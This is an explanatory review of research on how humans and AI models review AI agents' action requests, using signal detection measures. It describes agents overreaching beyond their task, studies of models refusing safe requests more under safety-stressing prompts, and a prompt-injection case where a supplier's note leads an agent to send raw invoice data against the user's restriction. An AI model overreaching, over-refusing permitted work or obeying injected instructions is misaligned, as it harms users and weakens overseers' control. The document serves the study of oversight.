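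Meta publishes the prevalence of hateful conduct, along with the number of posts it acts on, the share of those it finds before anyone reports them, and figures on appeals and restored posts. It doesn't publish the share of harmful posts it catches or the share of harmless posts it removes, so outsiders can't calculate d′ before and after the change. A company that loosened its review of agents' actions could calculate d′ by taking random samples of approved and denied actions from before and after the change. The same people would need to label all the samples under the same instructions, without knowing what the reviewer had decided.

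## Does telling security reviewers to look for threats make them catch more?

Programmers who review a colleague's code may not think about security unless asked, unlike content moderators, whose job is to look for violations. They also have to check other things, such as whether the code works and whether others can read it. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested how much difference asking makes. The study had software developers review code that somebody wanted to add to a system, which is closer to approving an agent's action than a trial or an asylum interview is.

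### Asking reviewers to focus on security

The 150 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, each reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which registered new users for a web service. The researchers had planted two flaws in the code. It wrote users' private details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. The first received no special instruction. The second read that the researchers were interested in security issues, along with a definition of a vulnerability. The third and fourth read the same text and also received a checklist, which had 22 general items for one group and 7 items chosen to fit this code for the other.

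| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction was only a few sentences long, but it had a very large effect, raising the probability of finding a vulnerability from 12% to 54%. Counting both flaws together, developers without the instruction found 8 and missed 58, while those with the instruction alone found 44 and missed 38. Braz and colleagues describe this as an eightfold rise in probability, but their figure is an odds ratio. The odds of finding a flaw were about 8.4 times as high, and the probability was 4.4 times as high.

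The checklists added no statistically significant benefit, even though both included items pointing to the two flaws. Of the 76 developers who received one, 32 thought it had helped. Several of those who missed the MD5 flaw said they hadn't known MD5 was unsafe, and an item telling them to check the algorithm wouldn't have taught them that. But the groups were small enough that a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

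The researchers did not measure false alarms, so nobody can calculate d′ or c. They also removed any other faults from the code, so the results can't show whether developers who were thinking about security overlooked ordinary bugs. This matters because a reviewer looking for an attack may not notice that an agent has misunderstood the request.

### Why a lower threshold is an unlikely explanation

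A lower threshold alone could in principle produce the same rise in detection, but it would also produce many more false alarms. Suppose each line of code is a separate item, and developers without the instruction wrongly flag 1% of harmless lines, or one or two lines per developer. Under the equal-width model, a threshold low enough to raise detection from 12% to 54% would make them flag about 14% of harmless lines, or more than 20 per developer. Nobody counted the false alarms, but that many would have been hard to overlook.

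The developers' explanations also suggest that the instruction changed where they looked. Those who missed the log flaw without the instruction most often said they had concentrated on something other than security. One had been working on the code's structure and readability "instead of security". These people had not looked for evidence of danger, so they can't have dismissed it as too weak. Three others said that finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". A reviewer who knows that an agent runs in a sandbox could easily make the same assumption.

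The instruction may also have worked as a hint. A developer who reads that researchers are interested in security issues will probably guess that the code contains some, just as the interrogators in Kassin's experiment expected guilt after hearing that most suspects were guilty. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it. If developers who were told to find security problems and found none were especially likely to quit, the measured gap would overstate the instruction's effect, although the dropout would have to be very uneven to account for most of the gap.

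An earlier experiment suggests that reviewers may catch more flaws even without hearing the word "security". Oliveira, Rosenthal and colleagues (2014), in *It's the Psychology Stupid*, showed 47 people, mostly professional developers, six short pieces of vulnerable code. For the first two, the researchers asked what the code did and how to modify it. For the next two, they also asked whether it could produce unexpected results. For the last two, they told participants that the code had a security flaw. The average scores for identifying the flaw, on a scale from 0 to 2, were 0.31, 0.90 and 1.10 respectively.

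Most of the improvement came with the question about unexpected results, which would suit an adjudicator as well as a guard. Some of it may have come from practice, because everyone went through the conditions in the same order. The first score was also low partly because nobody had yet asked the developers to find anything wrong. But knowledge alone was not enough, since 53% of the participants knew about a vulnerability and still failed to connect it with the code in front of them.

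These experiments compare people who are looking for danger with people who mostly are not. An adjudicator who reviews an agent's request to delete branches already knows they must decide whether to allow it. Guard framing should therefore produce a much smaller gain than Braz and colleagues found, unless the adjudicator takes "judge this fairly" to mean working out what the user wanted and never considers the damage.

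### Is it phishing, or what would you do?

A phishing email imitates a legitimate one to steal a password or install malicious software. *Better beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019) describes an experiment in which 152 people recruited online checked 40 emails on behalf of a fictional office worker. For each email, they answered "Is this a phishing e-mail?" and "What would you do if you received this e-mail?" The choices for the second question included clicking the link, deleting the message and reporting it as spam.

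When the same researchers first analysed the answers, in 2016, they found that the two questions produced different thresholds. People leaned towards calling a doubtful email legitimate (a positive c), but when asked what they would do with it, they leaned towards leaving it alone (a negative c). Their d′ was lower for the question about action. That drop is hard to interpret, because people delete plenty of genuine emails that merely bore them, and those deletions look like caution.

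In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, the factual question was stricter, since people reported forbidden features more readily than they declared a violation, but with phishing it was more lenient. Both results make sense if people consider the consequences of their answer. Declaring a violation may hurt somebody, while ignoring an email usually does little harm. Similarly, a reviewer might say that a command is probably not malicious and still decline to run it, so a developer who asks only whether the command is malicious could get more approvals than one who asks whether to run it.

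Looking for threats can make people suspicious of harmless material. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers included a message that told them to answer that it was not a phishing email. So many participants found the message suspicious and marked it as phishing that the researchers dropped the check.

Long experience of looking for deceit doesn't seem to help much either. Canfield and colleagues cite reviews of lie detection research which found that experts such as police officers detect lies no better than other people. The experts are more confident, though, and more inclined to think someone is lying, while most other people tend to believe what they hear. In signal detection terms, the experts have a different response bias (c) but the same sensitivity (d′).

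People's scores on the email test may be a poor measure of how safe they are at home. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave the test to people who had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. This group was about as good as the first at telling phishing from legitimate email, but their scores were unrelated to whether their computers had malicious software or had visited malicious sites. Many other things affect whether a computer gets infected, so the study could have missed a weak relationship.

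Changing reviewers' threshold for flagging a threat can be worthwhile even if they get no better at distinguishing threats from harmless actions. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, compared the costs and benefits of different ways to reduce phishing. They concluded that correcting people's response bias (their tendency to flag too many or too few emails) brings a greater net benefit than improving their ability to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones.

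### When threats are rare

In all these experiments, threats were much more common than they are at work. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated X-rays of baggage missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

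The effect comes mainly from a change in threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In most of them, targets appeared in 2–5% of trials in the rare condition and about half the trials in the other. When targets were rare, c was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations of the scores in these studies, a very large shift towards answering "nothing there". The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations and could easily have arisen by chance. The shift in c is probably somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a sign that journals may have published striking results more readily. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons.

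Some of this shift follows from the cost rule. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 3 and sets c at 0 when half of all bags contain a threat. That reviewer misses 7% of threats. If only 1% of bags contain a threat and the two errors are equally bad, the best c is about 1.5, and the reviewer would miss about half of the threats. Wolfe's participants missed 30%. If their d′ was near 3, they shifted c less than they would have if they only wanted to be right as often as possible.

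The shift is a problem at an airport because missing a weapon is worse than searching a harmless bag. If it is 99 times as bad, the best c for the same reviewer at 1% prevalence is back at 0. A guard's instructions are supposed to convey that difference. But the guard reads them once and then sees thousands of harmless bags, each of which slightly strengthens the impression that threats are rare.

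Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the shift between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers, so the title and the training evidently don't prevent it. However, none of these studies compared people who were told to guard with people who were told to judge fairly.

### How a guard drifts towards approval

Wolfe's account, which Caruso and colleagues summarise, involves two thresholds: how much evidence people need before they call something a threat, and how long they search before they give up. When threats are rare, people demand more evidence and tend to stop searching sooner. A quick "no" can also become automatic, so some people press the wrong key and realise a moment later.

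Feedback makes the drift worse. The shift in c was nearly one standard deviation larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When threats are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A reviewer of agents' actions seldom gets an explicit verdict, but may treat the absence of complaints after an approval as a sign that it was correct. That can be misleading, because colleagues may not notice for weeks that the agent deleted their branches.

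Without feedback, the drift can go the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe work by Levari and others in which people sorted items into categories one at a time. As one category became rarer, people who received no feedback began to include items they would previously have left out. Reviewing an agent's action can involve both searching and categorizing. Reading a long script for one dangerous line is much like searching a bag, while deciding whether "clean up old branches" covers the shared server is categorizing. A guard who rarely sees a serious threat and never learns the outcome might therefore start to treat mildly unusual commands as dangerous. In more realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards or cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the usual drift but did not reverse it.

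Some misses may come from mind wandering rather than from thresholds. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times each. The T appeared in 10% of trials for some people and 50% for others. A quarter of the trials were followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare.

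This is hard to reconcile with the finding that d′ stays the same. If the reviewer with a d′ of 3 approved a quarter of all requests without looking, the share of dangerous ones denied would fall from 93% to 70%, and d′ would appear to fall to about 2.2. But Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and the shift in threshold tends to be smaller without it, so mind wandering may have explained more of the effect in their experiment than it would elsewhere. The distinction matters in practice because a reviewer who has become too lenient might respond to a reminder of the harm a false approval can do, while one whose mind is wandering needs a break or a shorter queue.

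### What reduced the misses

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection. It interrupted long runs of trials with rare targets and no feedback with short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, so they seem to have worked at least partly by bringing people's threshold for reporting a target back down.

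The same approach helped newly trained American airport screeners in 2013. They examined five sets of X-rayed bags, and banned objects were rare in all but the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners were better at finding threats in the fourth set and kept some of that improvement in the fifth.

Misleading people about their mistakes can also make them catch more. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and others that told people they had missed targets when there were none, and those people then detected more of the real ones. In a simulated breast-screening task, Kunar and others exaggerated how much people had missed, which made them too ready to report cancer. An employer would struggle to keep up this deception for long, and reviewers who found out might stop believing accurate feedback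 too.

Adding test cases isn't always better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting images with known abnormalities did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. The rarest kinds of threat may also need separate treatment. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. Similarly, a reviewer who is alert to agents overwriting files, because it happens regularly, could still miss the first attempt to copy a password to an outside server.

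### Resolving doubt in favour of national security

Under the US government's national guidelines for access to classified information, which took their current form in 2017, any doubt about a person "will be resolved in favor of the national security". In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that clearance decisions should "err, if they must, on the side of denials". Anthropic gives its AI reviewer almost the same instruction in its quick first pass.

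Yet the officials who apply this default are called adjudicators, and most of their other instructions fit that title. They have to consider the whole person, including favourable information, and weigh how serious any misconduct was, how long ago it happened and whether the person has changed since. The guidelines combine an adjudicator's method with a guard's default, so a developer could do the same in a prompt.

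The default is much stricter than the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". When a defence contractor's employee contests a refusal of clearance, the government must produce evidence for any disputed facts. The employee must then explain those facts or show why they no longer matter, and loses if doubt remains. An official who thought an applicant 80% likely to be trustworthy could therefore refuse clearance, although that probability would be more than enough in a civil case. The guidelines don't specify how much doubt justifies refusal, but an official who required 95% confidence would be treating a wrongly granted clearance as 19 times as bad as a wrongly refused one.

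Agencies grant most of the clearances they decide. Officials may still follow the default, since most applicants give them little reason for doubt and people with obvious problems may never apply. Measuring the default's effect would require giving the same files to officials working under the ordinary standard, and nobody seems to have done so. Outcomes are little help because the government, like a parole board, never learns which of its refusals were mistaken.

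A clearance investigation also takes weeks or months and actively looks for problems, so investigators have already gathered whatever might cause doubt by the time officials apply the default. A reviewer may have only a few seconds and a one-line description of a command. Most of the developers who missed the log flaw without a security instruction had no doubts about that line, so telling them to reject anything doubtful would not have made them notice it.

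## What is known about people who approve AI agents' actions?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests in one Anthropic count and 97% in a later one. Anthropic cites the 93% figure to explain why it built an AI reviewer, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

Neither figure shows on its own that users are careless, because most requests are safe. OpenAI's AI reviewer approved 99% of the Codex actions it checked, and boredom can't explain its approvals. Users may also refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, such as having thought of a simpler way to do the task.

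*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle agents' approval requests. 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Someone who approves test runs without reading them may still check a deletion, which is a reasonable use of limited attention. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and they probably overstate how careful they are.

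Users who scrutinize only some requests can catch the dangerous ones only if those look dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain enough (a few reports involved both). The paper gives the example of the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Since every report describes something that went wrong, the study can't show how often users approve dangerous requests.

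### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan measured this more directly, by deciding in advance which of an agent's actions went beyond its task. In the study, 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, appointments and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

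Each participant used one of three permission systems. Thirty-four people used per-action approval and decided whether to allow each action. Forty-four used automated review, in which a model had already let 8 required actions through, and decided on the other 10, which included all the overreach. Thirty-five used standing rules and began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The system then asked them about an action only if their rule for it was "ask".

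| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests shown per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

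The 66.8% in the second row doesn't show that standing rules made people more willing to approve, because the groups didn't decide on the same actions. Everyone in the first two groups decided on all seven overreach actions, while people with standing rules decided only on those they had set to "ask". Someone who strongly objected to an agent reading private messages could choose "never", and the system would block the action without asking. That objection would not count in the 66.8%, but in either of the other groups it would have lowered the approval rate. "Allow" rules also kept some likely approvals out of the count, but fewer, since they let 15 overreach actions run while "never" rules blocked 31.

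The first row avoids this problem because it counts every overreach action, however the system handled it. But the groups were not entirely random. Yan randomly assigned people to the three systems, then recruited more people for standing rules alone to even up the numbers. Among the 94 people originally assigned, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval, so the later recruits did not create the gap. However, only 16 of those 94 had standing rules.

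The extra approvals look more like leniency than poorer judgement. In the original sample, people with standing rules also let through about 3.8 percentage points more of the required actions. If overreach counts as dangerous and required actions as safe, d′, which measures how well the two were told apart, was about 1.8 with per-action approval and 1.6 with standing rules. Meanwhile c, which measures the bias towards approval, rose from about 0.7 to 1.2. These figures are rough, and they describe each system as a whole rather than just the people using it, because five required actions ran without a request under standing rules.

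### Why "ask" gave little protection

People with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This option only postpones the decision, though it sounds cautious. Both actions that read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Even so, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for private information and only 10 chose "never".

Some people approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an agent to handle several sample actions. In 56 cases, someone said "never" to an action, wrote an "ask" rule that covered it, and then received a request for it. Participants approved 24 of those requests.

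Of the three groups, the people who had just written rules let through the most overreach. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, so they looked less closely, but the experiment can't show whether that is the reason. All three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control, so that feeling was a poor indicator of how much the system blocked.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, including all 31 who received that request under standing rules. Leaving out the call lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the pattern remains. A traveller may also want $12 travel insurance, and nobody in the simulation was risking their own money or messages. However, overreach made up 39% of the proposed actions and is probably much rarer in ordinary use, and people tend to miss more threats when they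 are rare.

### Showing what an action would do

Yan gave all three groups the same descriptions of each action. Hossain and colleagues varied the descriptions instead, using cases where an action is dangerous because of what the agent did earlier. In one, the user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

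Each of the four displays, C0 to C3, had 20 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the approval rates.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0: short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| C1: exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 | 0.6 |
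| C2: details, user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| C3: the same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.8 | 0.2 |

In the invoice case, the C3 display shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still has to notice that this breaks the user's restriction. C2 contains the same facts, but the reviewer has to find the connection in the log.

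It is uncertain whether organising the facts (C3) prevents more unsafe approvals than just supplying them (C2). After adjustment for differences between the cases, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with C3 than with C2, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

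The fuller displays may also have changed how reviewers saw their job. Unlike C0 and C1, C2 and C3 repeat what the user prohibited, which gives reviewers a specific boundary to protect. The fall in c could therefore come partly from this reminder, as well as from better evidence.

Decisions took about 17 seconds longer under C3 than under C0, which would add about 28 minutes a day for someone handling 100 requests. Yan's participants spent only about 8 seconds on each request under per-action approval. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made just 12 decisions, so it is unknown whether they would still have read the full display by the hundredth.

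### Do reviewers become more lenient with practice?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 reviewers who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. It rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth.

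These rates are far below 93% partly because reviewers could leave comments without approving the code or asking for changes, which they did in more than half of reviews in the earlier period. They were also judging finished work that somebody could still correct, while a permission request may concern a command that will run immediately.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good. They may have had too much work, since the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Or they may have become used to approving and inspected the code less. Yu and colleagues favour the last explanation, mainly because the number of comments per review fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79, and tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most.

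A drop in comments is weaker evidence of less careful reading than it seems. Reviewers usually have less to say about something they approve, however carefully they read it, and better code gives them less to correct.

In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which counts against a general drift towards leniency. Reviewers' approval of agents' code was also more closely related to how many agent submissions they had reviewed than to the date, which is some evidence that the agents didn't simply improve. But each reviewer's count rises over time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

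The study did not measure code quality. If the agents improved, a reviewer with the same d′ and threshold would approve more of their work without becoming less careful. To establish habituation, researchers would need to show that experienced reviewers let through more faults of the same kind.

Even an overseer who runs many tests or writes many comments may not be reviewing effectively. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents' coding work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others.

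### What people think the job is

Reviewers may adopt a role before anyone gives them one. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 67.3% of practitioners said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, and an adjudicator would consider the same thing. But 56.1% said they would never grant an agent administrator access, which is closer to a guard's approach. The same person could easily act as an adjudicator for a test run and as a guard for a change to system settings.

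People asked to review an AI's work may also do a task they already know instead. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work. The researchers told participants that university rules required a human to check an AI grader's marks and identify possible errors. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later agreed that this was inefficient and that they could not have checked everything.

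One participant knew the job was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits of grading exams" because of how the answers were laid out. Participants wanted their responsibilities explained more clearly. When they designed their own screens, two of the four groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark and included only a button for finishing the whole task.

Participants also differed over which errors to look for, even when they had received the same instructions. One mainly checked answers with full marks for points the student hadn't earned, and felt bad about taking them away. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, reasoning that "too many points do not hurt the student", and found the work more satisfying. Faas and colleagues did not measure which approach found more errors. People who choose such different priorities for themselves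 may also respond differently to a sentence about their role.

A programmer who reviews an agent's branch deletion could make a similar substitution. They might approve the command because it is competent and they would have tidied the branches the same way, without checking whether the user authorised it.

### Feeling responsible for the result

A guard framing might work by making reviewers feel responsible for the actions they approve. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether people feel less responsible when software limits their choices. Their 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies and had up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. An AI system ruled out unsafe actions, leaving each person with six, four, two or one. Participants could also reject all the remaining actions.

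In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people who had been left with one action felt less responsible than the others did. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two made no significant difference.

Accepting or rejecting a single action is much like answering a permission request, so the result suggests that such requests could weaken a reviewer's sense of responsibility, whatever the developer calls the role. People in this group rejected the action in only about 3% of decisions, which doesn't show they were careless, because the recommended action was correct in the first nine emergencies. Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt but didn't test whether those who felt less responsible examined the situation less carefully. They also gave everyone the same job, so the study can't show whether describing it differently would have restored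 people's sense of responsibility.

### Checking a decision that someone has already made

A reviewer sees the agent's proposed action before deciding whether it is right, which may affect how they interpret further evidence. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 people to answer 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, people saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching it online.

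On average, doing the research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Overall, participants were right 73–74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 and 73% for ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI's answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, in which people favour evidence that supports what they already believe. That is plausible, but some questions may themselves have been misleading. If the easiest information to find supports the wrong answer, even an unbiased person who researches the question will become more confident in that answer. People did become less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so researching the questions was of some use.

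An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests a partial remedy. Some of the 192 participants read an older model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They were more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, but not overall. The result was exploratory and needs repeating. It fits the evidence that considering the opposite case helps more than being told to be fair.

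Reviewers have much less than 20 minutes to research most permission requests. These requests also concern actions rather than factual questions, so a reviewer may need to find out what the user wanted as well as what is true.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people either to judge an agent's requests fairly or to guard a boundary, while keeping everything else the same.

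One closely related experiment changed the description of the worker instead of the reviewer. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, managers checked documents that contained the same errors but that they believed came from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human. Among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, those who thought an AI employee had written the document checked it 16% less intensively than those who thought it came from an AI tool. They also held the AI more accountable for the errors and themselves less. There was little sign of an effect among other managers, so the result depends on a subgroup and may not hold up. If it does, a label can change how carefully people check identical work, which makes it more plausible that the reviewer's own title also has an effect.

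It is also unknown whether a title would affect users and security officers in the same way. A user wants the agent to finish the task, so a user told to guard against it might ignore the instruction after the first few delays. A security officer has less to gain from an approval and may already think like a guard. Yan's participants stood in for the agent's user, so their decisions are weak evidence of how professional reviewers would decide.

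Framing could also have a large effect on doubtful requests and still hardly change the overall approval rate. Suppose 5% of requests are doubtful, and a guard framing raises the refusal rate for those requests by 30 percentage points. Overall approval would fall by only 1.5 points, from 93% to 91.5%.

No one has tested whether people still act on the role they were given after hundreds of safe requests. Yan's participants supervised 18 actions, and a busy programmer could receive that many requests in a morning.

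## Do AI reviewers approve less when told to guard?

Role experiments are easier to run on AI models than on people because a model can judge the same request under dozens of prompts without getting tired or remembering the earlier versions. In these experiments, models usually deny more requests when the prompt stresses safety, but they seldom become much better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones. Most of the models were not approving an agent's next action, and nobody seems to have compared calling a model a guard with calling it an adjudicator while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

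### Refusing more without discriminating better

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Mohan Gupta and Sandy Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight families of system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a user's request. The "Refuse" prompts prioritized preventing harm, and the "Answer" prompts prioritized direct help. The other families stressed behaviors like asking about unclear requests or relying on evidence.

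The average c was 0.302 under Refuse prompts and 0.553 under Answer prompts, and all 13 models were stricter under Refuse. Prompts had a much smaller and less consistent effect on d′. At a d′ of 2.4, close to the average in the study, a model with these average values of c would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests under a Refuse prompt and 74% under an Answer prompt. It would also refuse 6.7% of safe requests under Refuse and 4.0% under Answer. If 1% of 10,000 requests were unsafe, switching from Answer to Refuse would lead it to refuse about 7 more unsafe requests and about 265 more safe ones.

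This shift in c is a quarter of the gap between the hypothetical adjudicator and guard. A real adjudicator might differ from a guard by even less, because an Answer prompt favours the user while an adjudicator should favour neither side.

Each family also came in three levels of detail. The vague prompts gave a priority, such as "Be safety-first when responding." The explicit prompts added conditions, and the longest ones also gave instructions for uncertain cases. As detail increased, average c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 and then 0.363, while d′ stayed at about 2.4.

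The longest Refuse prompts tell the model to ask a question when the user's intent is unclear, and to help with harmless tasks that merely mention something unsafe, so an instruction to refuse when in doubt may not be why models became stricter. The averages also cover all eight families. The longest Answer prompts mention refusing harmful requests and the vague ones don't, which could lower c even without telling the model what to do when in doubt.

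Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals as denials, so a model that asked a question or offered a safer alternative counted as not refusing, even if the request was dangerous. Prompts that encouraged questions raised the share of responses asking one from 32% to 47%, whereas Refuse prompts raised refusals only from 15.5% to 20.8%. Counting questions as non-refusals may explain why d′ appeared slightly lower under the prompts about asking questions and relying on evidence (about 2.3) than under Answer prompts (2.5). The labels are also uncertain, because the automated classifier agreed with a human on only 72 of 105 responses.

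The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt. Among the ten models that received all 850 requests, d′ ranged from about 1.0 to 3.0. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received at most 30 requests each, too few for a reliable score. All 13 models decided whether to answer a user themselves, and they might set a different threshold when deciding whether to approve an agent's action.

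### Strict and lenient policies

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave AI models a task closer to approval. Each model read a safety policy and a record of what an agent had done, then labelled the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. The main difference from an approval request is that the agent had already acted.

The researchers wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy, covering the same six kinds of wrongdoing. In the strict version, they used phrases such as "must not" and told the model to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. They softened these to phrases such as "should avoid" in the lenient version and told the model to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Each model judged 200 records under both versions. The table shows how many verdicts changed, and the results of two subtler changes to the policy. Its last two columns exclude the changes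 expected from running an identical prompt again.

| AI reviewer | Strict policy changed to lenient | Same meaning, different wording | Safe behaviour described first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 6.8% |

Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 516 verdicts, 515 from unsafe to safe. The models followed the instruction, but the two policies differed in both their default and the amount of harm they required, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

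The change also affected cases that people found clear. Each record had two human labels, one made under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. When the two labels agreed, the four smaller models still changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts. One of the two verdicts in each of those cases must contradict the human labels, so the models were denying too much under the strict policy, approving too much under the lenient one, or both. The number of changed verdicts isn't enough to determine which of these happened, or whether d′ changed.

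### Changing the presentation

Weng and colleagues also tested whether wording alone matters by rewriting the policy without changing its meaning. Some rewrites made active sentences passive, some used synonyms, and some moved an exception to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same burden of proof, default and required level of harm, among other things.

These rewrites still changed some verdicts. The paper gives the largest change as 9.1% beyond chance variation, for DeepSeek-V3.2 when an exception was moved to the front, but its own results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash when sentences were switched between active and passive. Switching from strict to lenient changed at least four times as many verdicts as the average harmless rewrite, so the researchers overstate the problem when they conclude that models respond to meaningful and meaningless changes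 with "comparable strength".

The closest thing to a pure framing test was a policy that described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour. The original policy might say that an agent "must not share private information without verified authorization". The safe-first version would begin by saying that the agent handles private information appropriately when it verifies authorisation before sharing. The original wording would suit a guard better, since it starts with what to keep out.

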